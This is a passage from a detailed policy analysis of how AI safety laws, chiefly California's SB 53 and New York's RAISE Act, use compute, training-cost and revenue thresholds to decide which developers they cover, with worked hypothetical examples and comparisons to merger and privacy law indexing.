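| 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Unknown |

Every test covers the established leader, so the choice of test matters mainly for the other three companies. If the purpose is to find risky models, the law should cover both laboratories and leave out the retailer. The compute test does this, and so does the cost test at these prices. If the purpose is to cover only companies that can afford to comply, the law should cover the young laboratory, which has billions from its investors, but a revenue test exempts it.

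The cost test covers the young laboratory only while chips are expensive to rent. Its training run took about 139 million chip-hours. If the rental price at the start of training had been 70 cents per chip-hour, the run would have cost $97 million and the laboratory would have been exempt, even though it would have had the same model and more money left.

A market-price rule is easier to apply to the foreign laboratory than any test that needs company accounts. Outsiders can estimate the cost of its training run from the published design, unless it used chips that nobody rents out. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $208 million, and the price would have to fall to 96 cents for the cost to drop to $100 million. Outsiders can't estimate the laboratory's revenue from the design, and a state attorney general may have trouble getting the accounts of a company with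 no American office.

### Objections to revenue tests

The official reason for adding a revenue test to SB 53 was companies' capacity to comply. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 says the test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Several common objections come down to revenue being a poor measure of risk, which is true but only partly relevant to that aim.

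One complaint is that revenue includes business unrelated to AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter critique of the bill, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them considering training a frontier model would have an extra reason to license one instead. The compute test resolves most of this objection, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations. The newsletter itself also predicts that companies outside AI will license models regardless of the law.

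Revenue from outside AI is also a fair measure of a company's ability to comply, since a retailer can pay an auditor from grocery sales. Counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic proposed, would track a company's involvement in AI more closely, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

A sharp cutoff might also discourage growth. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a concern that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid reaching $500 million in revenue. *More on SB 53* compares this with French rules that begin at 50 employees. The effect on growth depends on the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $490 million in sales and a 20 percent profit margin might hold back, because another $20 million in sales would earn it only $4 million. But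 a company whose sales are doubling every year would lose far more than $5 million by staying small. SB 53 also imposes lighter duties below the revenue line, so crossing it adds less cost.

A company could also try to split itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already look past such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests in banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. A rich company that pays an independent laboratory to train its model is harder to catch, because the two are not affiliates. But the fee counts as the laboratory's revenue, so this works only while the laboratory's total revenue is no more than $500 million a year.

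The young laboratory in the comparison is the most serious problem for a revenue test. *SB 53 FAQs*, which supported an earlier version of the bill with a $100 million revenue line, described OpenAI and xAI, the only developers then known to be covered, as extremely well resourced. Its evidence included xAI's reported valuation of up to $200 billion, but investors can value a company that highly before it has many customers. Supporters of the exemption usually argue that expensive duties would protect established companies from new competitors. That is a good reason to exempt a company with $40 million in the bank, but not one with $4 billion. Covering companies that pass a threshold for either revenue or research spending would fix this, but it would add another figure that the company calculates for itself.

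Cheap specialised models are a problem for every test in the table. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, researchers in 2022 altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some new and possibly deadlier than known agents. These were only designs, but no plausible threshold for training cost or company size would have covered the system. Newsom raised the same concern about small models in his veto message.

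Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks that need their own law. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models made by other developers. If a manageable number of smaller companies made such models, a second company-level law could cover them. If anyone could make such models, they suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, since strict limits on owning models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

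Legislators could use dangerous capabilities directly as the trigger. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, wants Congress to have a federal agency develop and update a definition based on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Mandatory testing could reduce that incentive, but the law would still need another threshold for who has to test.

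### How well cost predicts dangerous capability

Most of the evidence concerns compute and general ability, not training cost and danger. Arnold and colleagues say that bigger models are generally better, with some exceptions among specialised models. They add that this still holds now that reasoning models have arrived, because a model with more training compute still tends to perform better given the same compute per answer. That is a fair reply to the o1-mini example, which shows only that a small model can overtake older large ones.

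The link to danger is weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and some worrying results came from models trained with far fewer. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to investigate how to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour, they had got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidates. A paper on the exercise appeared in 2023, when no model had a published training estimate above 10^26 operations. The committee doesn't report how far the students would have got with a search engine, so the exercise is weak evidence that the chatbots added to the danger.

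Dollar cost is probably a worse predictor of danger than compute, because it also varies with chip prices. DeepSeek-V3, a capable model, cost about an eleventh as much to train as Llama 3.1-405B, even at the same price per chip-hour. A proper study would run the same tests for biological and cyber risks on many models with known training costs, but outsiders don't know those costs for most leading models.

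### What compliance costs

There is even less evidence about the cost of complying. *More on SB 53* calls such compliance programs expensive but gives no amount. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalize practices already followed by Anthropic and many other leading developers, such as publishing safety policies and detailed reports on their models. The California working group thought disclosure would be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for themselves.

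These statements are plausible for the largest companies, which have already hired the staff and written the policies. A company approaching the threshold for the first time may have to start from nothing. If it needs ten people at $500,000 a year each, compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 12.5 percent for the young laboratory with $40 million, but only about 0.4 percent of that laboratory's research spending.

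## California's SB 53 turns to company revenue in 2025

SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, replaced the earlier bill's $100 million training-cost threshold with a test of company revenue. The July 8, 2025 text had no cost or revenue threshold. It applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It mainly required these developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much less than SB 1047 would have required. Within two months, the legislature had added a revenue threshold and raised it fivefold.

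### From $100 million to $500 million

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis for a July 16 hearing that a developer would also need more than $100 million in annual gross revenue to count as large. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups, and it noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a proposal nine days earlier. It also cited the governor's working group on the limits of compute as a measure of risk.

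Turning to revenue is an odd response to those limits, because revenue is probably an even worse guide to risk. The passage the committee quoted also includes the working group's objection to dollar costs, but the committee didn't say whether that objection was why Wiener dropped the cost floor.

By the September 11 hearing, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave no reason for choosing $500 million in particular.

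The September text also created lighter duties for developers below the revenue threshold, instead of exempting them entirely as the July amendments would have. The table shows the duties each version would have placed on a developer with a model above 10^26 operations.

| Yearly revenue | July 8 text | July committee amendments | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
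| More than $100 million, up to $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| More than $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Compared with the July amendments, the September text therefore helped companies in the middle row and added duties for those in the top row.

The final September text also covers fewer models. The July 8 text required a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations to publish a report on every new general-purpose model it released, including small ones. The final text requires reports only on models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. So the drafters added a company-level threshold but moved away from the company-wide regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan favored.

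The trade groups that objected to company-level tests, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the September text covered models only from companies with at least $500 million in revenue. This overlooks the lighter duties for companies below that threshold. The groups cited DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a risky model, but DeepSeek-V3 was so far below 10^26 operations that the bill would not have covered it even without a revenue test.

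The legislature accepted part of the argument. The Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require another law. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

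### The two tiers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

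A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. Most of the Act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
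|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No extra duty |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
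| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statement about following the framework |
| Employees | Don't retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The clause behind the $1 million penalty in the last row names only large frontier developers, although Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes the penalty as applying to frontier developers in general. If a smaller frontier developer never publishes its basic report, the attorney general can't seek a fine under that clause. The lighter duties are therefore weaker than they look, although the smaller company's employees can still sue over retaliation, and the attorney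 general might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

The Act is less clear about companies that build on other companies' models. In the earlier example of a startup that trains Llama 3.1-405B further, Meta's operations and the startup's add up to 1.08 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and the startup used only 7 × 10^25 operations. On that reading, the startup has trained a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, and nobody owes any duties for the model. A court could instead add Meta's operations to the startup's, because the definition refers back to the rule that counts the original training run.

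### What the revenue test avoids

SB 53 does not require anyone to calculate the cost of a training run, so changes in the price of chips or rented computing power do not affect whether the law covers a developer.

The Act also avoids the RAISE Act's question of which run was "final". A developer must still count operations, including those from every later stage of training, so it gains nothing by calling the last month a separate run. The Act does not address abandoned runs or synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the compute used for them counts.

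Revenue is also less commercially sensitive than training cost. To defend a cost estimate, a developer might have to show a regulator its chip contracts and utilisation, which its competitors would very much like to see. Listed companies already publish their revenue, and private ones usually calculate it for investors and tax authorities.

But the Act doesn't require a developer to tell the state its revenue or how many operations it used. A private laboratory that publishes only the basic report implies that its revenue was $500 million or less, and outsiders may be unable to check this.

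### Whose revenue, and from which year

An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory inside a large group can therefore exceed the revenue threshold even if its own sales are low. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from launches and satellite internet, so xAI exceeds the threshold however little it earns from its models. The purchase probably didn't change xAI's status under SB 53, because Musk already controlled both companies.

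Timing matters more when the buyer and the laboratory were previously unrelated. Suppose the retailer from the earlier comparison, with $20 billion in revenue, buys the young laboratory, with $40 million, in March 2027. The Act counts the 2026 revenue of the developer and "its affiliates", but doesn't specify whether those companies must have been affiliates in 2026. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer in March 2027 if current ownership counts, but stays in the lighter tier until January 2028 if ownership in 2026 counts. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the laboratory can draw on the retailer's money as soon as the sale closes.

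If the retailer buys only the model and not the company, the Act may not apply to the retailer. The retailer hasn't trained a frontier model, so on a literal reading it isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The Act also doesn't define "control". An investor that owns 60 percent of a laboratory's voting shares clearly controls it, but one with 35 percent, two board seats and a contract to supply all the laboratory's chips only might. Whether it does could determine which tier the laboratory is in.

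The Act refers to the gross revenue that companies in a group "collectively had" but doesn't address sales between them, so the total can be disputed. Suppose a laboratory has $250 million in revenue and its parent has $300 million, of which $100 million comes from renting chips to the laboratory. Adding the two figures gives $550 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within a group, would show $450 million.

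Companies whose financial year isn't the calendar year have to recalculate their revenue by calendar year. If a company earned $400 million in the year to June 2026 and $700 million in the year to June 2027, spread evenly over each year, its revenue for calendar 2026 was $550 million. It became a large frontier developer in January 2027, even though its last full set of accounts showed only $400 million.

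A fast-growing company can also stay in the lighter tier for up to a year after its revenue exceeds the threshold. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 could release a model in December 2027 without a framework. It would need one on January 1, 2028, because the Act provides no grace period. Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to prepare well in advance.

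### Which developers the test reaches

The 2026 test uses revenue from calendar 2025. Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) each took in more than $100 billion that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions. Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since, so both should remain above the threshold in 2027. xAI passes the threshold when its affiliates' revenue is counted.

For these five companies, coverage depends entirely on compute. Public estimates put xAI clearly above 10^26 operations and OpenAI very probably above it, with Google and Anthropic likely and Meta less certain. In the letter of support that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The company evidently expected the law to apply to it, which is better evidence than a speculative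 compute estimate for Claude Opus 4.

Every developer with a published training-compute estimate above 10^26 operations has revenue above $500 million, so the lighter tier has no publicly known members. Its most likely members are companies like the young laboratory in the earlier comparison. Large Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance have revenue far above the threshold, so all of the Act's requirements would apply to them if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and California could enforce the law against them.

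The $500 million revenue test doesn't currently appear to exempt any company whose training runs are publicly known. Its effect will depend on which companies reach 10^26 operations next.

### Who can change the thresholds

Unlike SB 1047's $100 million threshold, the $500 million threshold is not indexed to inflation. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in first-year dollars, so the full duties would gradually reach smaller companies.

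The July 8 text let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to add less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the leaders, unless the legislature passed another law. The September amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* credits this process with making the definitions adaptable, although the legislature could always have amended them. The Act adds a regular report, which might prompt lawmakers to act.

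The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and follow any federal definition that fits the Act's purposes. These criteria are close to the working group's. Revenue meets the working group's criteria fairly well, except for outside verification, though a developer may not yet know around the turn of the year which tier it will be in.

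The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis estimated that the review could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on all three definitions until June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no recommendation filed. If the department recommends a different figure, the legislature would have to pass a bill in 2027 to adopt it, and an ordinary bill would normally take effect in January 2028.

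## New York's RAISE Act drops training cost for revenue, and other bills follow

New York adopted the revenue test after California did, though its legislature had first passed a bill based on training cost. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced that bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. Both houses passed it on June 12. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

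### Three definitions

The table compares the March 2025 bill, the June version and the 2026 amendment of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | March 2025 (A6453) | June 2025 (A6453-B) | 2026 amendment (A9449/S8828) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, or any model distilled from such a model | The same, but a distilled model must itself cost more than $5 million | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
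| Company with the full duties | Has trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million and spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models | Has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models | Has trained or begun training a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Buyer of all rights to a model | Takes over the duties | Takes over the duties | No such rule |
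| Universities | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research if they are in New York |

Under both 2025 versions, any company that had trained a frontier model from scratch had already spent more than $100 million on it. The $100 million total therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from other models.

The $5 million figure also mattered only for distilled models. Moving it from the definition of the company to the definition of the model mainly helped the largest developers. If a company trained a frontier model for $400 million and distilled a small version of it for $1 million, the March bill treated the small version as a frontier model too and required a safety protocol before its release. Under the June version, the small model did not count as a frontier model because it cost less than $5 million.

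The change could matter in unusual cases for a company that only distilled models. If a company had spent $6 million on one distilled model and $1 million on each of 95 others, its total would have been $101 million, and the March bill would have covered it. Under the June version, only the $6 million model counted toward the total.

The total had no time limit, so a company that passed the threshold remained a large developer permanently. Under the 2026 amendment, a company whose revenue falls to $500 million or less leaves the top tier the following January.

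### Was a company spending $5 million covered?

While Hochul was considering the bill, its opponents and supporters disagreed about how small a company it would cover. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, said on a campaign page that the Act applied to developers who spent more than $5 million on compute for a frontier model or a model distilled from one. A footnote on the same page instead put the threshold for frontier models that weren't distilled at $100 million.

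The bill's text contradicts the AI Alliance's main claim. A model trained from scratch for $5 million could not be a frontier model, because it cost less than $100 million. A model distilled for $6 million could be one, but the Act's requirements applied only to large developers, so its developer had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. The March bill had the same result in a different way.

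The AI Alliance also complained that the bill excluded smaller foreign developers because they spent too little on compute. That complaint describes the text more accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that $5 million was enough.

The Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The newsletter writer Zvi, who supported the bill, replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He was probably right, or very nearly right, about direct duties, because a startup could have become a large developer only by spending more than $100 million on frontier models or by buying all the rights to one.

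Zvi also reported a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be making distilled models that cost over $5 million. Companies in the second group would not automatically have been large developers either, since spending $5 million on one model would have left a company $95 million short of the required total.

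One of Zvi's readers worried that, without a $5 million floor for distilled models, the law might cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and then let an intern distill a large open model for a few hundred dollars. Even the March bill would not have covered that fund. Money spent on a specialised model counted only if that model passed both thresholds and so qualified as a frontier model, and the intern's model cost less than $5 million.

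Law firms kept confusing versions of the bill after Hochul signed it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the law she signed in December using the March definitions, and lists audit and whistleblower provisions that the legislature had removed before passing the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audit. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, combines the new revenue test with the distillation clause that the amendment would soon delete. A company relying on that summary might think that a model it distilled for $6 million was a frontier model under the new law.

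### What the distillation clause would have done

Supporters of the distillation clause wanted it to subject companies like DeepSeek to New York's rules, according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* notes that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training its model on ChatGPT's answers. One of Lapowsky's sources said "They just let China off the hook" when Hochul proposed dropping the clause.

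On DeepSeek's published figures, the clause would not have covered it, even if OpenAI's accusation was true. The model DeepSeek learned from had to be a frontier model, and no model released before DeepSeek-V3 has a published estimate above 10^26 operations. V3's reported cost of $5.576 million was above the $5 million floor, but DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, and any price below about $1.79 would have put the cost under the floor. DeepSeek would also have been more than $90 million short of the $100 million total.

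The clause might have covered a later company that distilled much larger models, but that company would have had other ways to avoid it. The original model had to qualify through its own operations and cost, not through distillation, so if a company distilled a frontier model into a second model and the second into a third, the third didn't count. The definition also included only "supervised learning", in which a model learns to imitate examples. A developer that used a larger model to score a smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation.

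The clause would have had more effect on the largest developers' own small models. MultiState gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of cheaper models distilled from flagships. Suppose a large developer trains a flagship for $500 million and distills a $20 million version that most of its customers use. The June text required a safety protocol for both models and prohibited the developer from releasing either if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

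The AI Alliance objected that an open-source developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model that other people might distill from its own. The June text required a developer's testing plan to consider whether others could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk. But a model distilled for less than $5 million wasn't a frontier model, so this requirement was narrower than the AI Alliance claimed. The objection fits the March bill better, because that version referred to any "foundation model".

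The 2026 amendment removes the clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The amended text adds the compute for later modifications to the compute for the original model. But a distilled model is usually a separate, smaller model, so the compute for the model it was distilled from probably doesn't count. In the example, the developer would have to report on its $500 million flagship but probably not on the $20 million version.

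### Buyers and universities

Under the June text, the buyer of a model also became the large developer if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none. This applied even if the buyer had spent nothing on training. For example, a bank that paid $10 million for a bankrupt laboratory's only frontier model would have taken on the duties for it.

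A seller that kept any right to the model, such as permission to use it in its own products, remained responsible. So did a publisher that let people download a model under a license. The clause was less clear when the seller was too small to be a large developer. Read literally, it could have made a company a large developer for buying a single $6 million distilled model from such a seller. The drafters presumably meant only to transfer existing duties.

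The amended law has no equivalent rule, so, as under SB 53, a company that only buys a model seems not to be covered. The law does require a large frontier developer to renew a disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. It also allows fines against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. That might apply to a buyer, but the law doesn't define "large frontier model."

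The 2025 bills exempted accredited colleges and universities only for their academic research. A university selling access to its model would have lost the exemption for that business. If it sold all the rights to a research model, the buyer would have become the large developer.

The exemption made little practical difference under a cost test, because few universities could spend $100 million on one training run. It matters more under a revenue test, because some universities take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations would otherwise put them in the top tier. The amendment nevertheless limits the exemption to universities in New York, and adds one for Empire AI, a public-private research partnership in the state. A university in Boston that released such a model to users in New York would have to comply.

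### The bargain with Hochul

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on December 9, 2025, almost six months after passing it, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. She had ten days to act, not counting Sundays. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she sent back a version that same day with the entire text crossed out and replaced with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The message to legislators was "Take it or leave it", according to one of Lapowsky's sources.

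New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed, through a procedure known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes.

The legislators recovered some of what Hochul had cut. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. But the sponsors lost the distillation clause, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the use of computing cost to determine which companies the law covers.

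Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of some of the duties. For example, the June text required "appropriate safeguards" without listing any. But the criticism doesn't explain the switch from training cost to revenue. In her signing memo, Hochul listed the changes as standardized safety frameworks, incident reports and the new office, and didn't mention the threshold.

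She gave a more relevant explanation when she announced the signing, saying that the law creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The threshold seems to have changed because New York adopted the new one along with the rest of California's text. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

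Some people involved suspected political pressure. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One anonymous source told Lapowsky that the group had "scared" the governor, but this was a guess. Bores himself had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul at a fundraiser. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions.

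### A week with a cost threshold

The law Hochul signed in December was still the June text. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) noted in early January that the statute "as literally enacted" used compute-cost thresholds, although the article analyzed the version that would replace them.

The June text was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved that date to January 1, 2027, but it passed its second chamber on March 11 and Hochul didn't sign it until March 27, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On a literal reading, New York's $100 million threshold was therefore in force for about a week. This had no known practical effect, since lawyers were already telling companies to prepare for the revenue test.

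### Who gained and lost coverage

The amended law divides developers into two tiers, as SB 53 does. The table shows how the June 2025 text and the amended law would apply to seven invented cases. "Full" means all the duties in that version of the law, and "lighter" means the duties of a frontier developer with no more than $500 million in revenue.

| Developer | June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
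| Established leader: $40 billion in revenue, 3 × 10^26 operations costing $417 million | Full | Full |
| Young laboratory: $40 million in revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations costing $278 million | Full | Lighter |
| Rich company with a cheap run: $20 billion in revenue, 1.1 × 10^26 operations costing $90 million | None | Full |
| Small company with the same cheap run: $40 million in revenue | None | Lighter |
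| Maker of a protein-design model: 2 × 10^26 operations costing $278 million | Full | None |
| Company that has distilled 20 frontier models at $6 million each | Full | None |
| Buyer of all rights to a covered model | Full | Probably none |

The switch to a revenue threshold matters most for young laboratories, which it frees from most of their duties. City & State New York notes that the cost test would also have covered AI companies in countries such as China, where revenue is generally lower. But a Chinese developer would still have had to spend more than $100 million on frontier models to be covered, and a large Chinese technology company would exceed the revenue threshold anyway.

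The June text required the young laboratory to publish a safety protocol and exposed it to the same maximum fines as the largest developers. The amended law gives it only lighter duties like California's, and the main penalty clause, which caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers. New York also has no counterpart to SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers, though Bores's office thought existing labor law already covered most such cases. The lighter duties are therefore even harder to enforce in New York than in California.

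The amended law covers companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. The June law's paired test exempted those that spent $100 million or less. A company's revenue now determines only which tier it is in. No newly covered company is publicly known.

The protein-design model is no longer covered because the amendment applies only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. The June text covered any AI model that passed both thresholds. MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is right for companies that already have high revenue, but it overstates the amended law's effect on those that don't, which have far fewer duties under it.

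### New York's register of large developers

New York also addresses a weakness in SB 53, which doesn't require developers to tell the state when they pass the revenue threshold. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement at least every two years, and a privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The office will publish the names of developers that have filed.

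The public will therefore be able to see which companies acknowledge passing both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but not the figures themselves. If a well-known developer is missing from the list, journalists or competitors can ask whether its revenue is too low or its models too small.

A company that fails to file when required faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees it owes. The full-year fine is less than a tenth of 1 percent of revenue for any company above the threshold. The fees fund the office, and large developers split them in "pro rata shares", which the law doesn't define. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies filed, equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were based on revenue, Alphabet or Meta would pay far more than Anthropic.

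The office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. It must also recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report, beginning in January 2028. The legislature would presumably have to pass another act to change the $500 million figure.

### Illinois, Congress and the remaining cost tests

The $500 million revenue test has since appeared in Illinois's SB 315 and in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026. A shared test helps companies that operate nationally, because they have to calculate only one figure. But each new law that copies the test will also regulate young laboratories lightly while their revenue is below the threshold.

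The choice of threshold matters more in a federal law, because Congress could prevent states from applying their own. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. If Congress did so and imposed the main duties based on revenue alone, states might be unable to cover well-funded companies with few customers.

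Bills introduced in Michigan and Massachusetts still use the $100 million training-cost figure. If one became law, a developer would have to calculate the cost of its training compute for that state and its revenue for another, and it could be covered in one state but not the other.

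## How other laws keep dollar thresholds up to date

A dollar figure in a law stays the same until someone changes it, unless the law includes a rule for adjusting it. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation every year, while SB 53 left its $500 million threshold fixed and called for yearly recommendations from a state department. Older US laws on mergers, privacy, cash and banking have used several other methods, some for decades. The closest parallel to a training-cost threshold is the US limit on computer exports, because that technology also kept getting cheaper.

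### Merger notices and national output

Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government and wait before completing it. In 2000 Congress set the minimum deal size that can require notice at $50 million and tied it to gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents and companies produce. *Clayton Act 7A* adjusts the threshold each year by the percentage change in GNP since the year ending September 2003. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set it at $133.9 million from February 17, 2026.

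That is about 4.6 percent a year over 22 years. The notice also converts other round figures, including the two that appear in AI laws. An original $100 million is now $267.8 million, and an original $500 million is now $1.339 billion.

GNP grows faster than prices because it also reflects growth in what the economy produces. The same notice adjusts filing fees by consumer prices and adjusts the deal sizes that determine those fees by GNP. Since 2022 the highest fee has risen 9 percent, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million, while the deal size at which companies pay it has risen 17 percent, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion. GNP is a sensible choice for deal sizes if the aim is to keep reviewing mergers of about the same importance to the economy.

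The merger rules and forms use the words "(as adjusted)" to mark each dollar figure that should change, so one yearly notice updates them all. This avoids the problem in SB 1047, whose inflation clause did not cover one instance of the $10 million fine-tuning figure.

### An index that nobody applied

California's consumer privacy law applies to businesses with more than $25 million in yearly revenue, among others. It provided for an inflation adjustment to that threshold in January of every odd-numbered year. But each adjustment required the state to issue new regulations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3286* (2024), an analysis of a bill to change the procedure.

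At the end of 2024, almost five years after the law took effect, the threshold was still $25 million. It rose to $26.625 million on January 1, 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), and a draft statement by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) confirms the date. The 6.5 percent increase excludes inflation from the law's first two and a half years because the formula now in the statute covers only the two years from August 2022.

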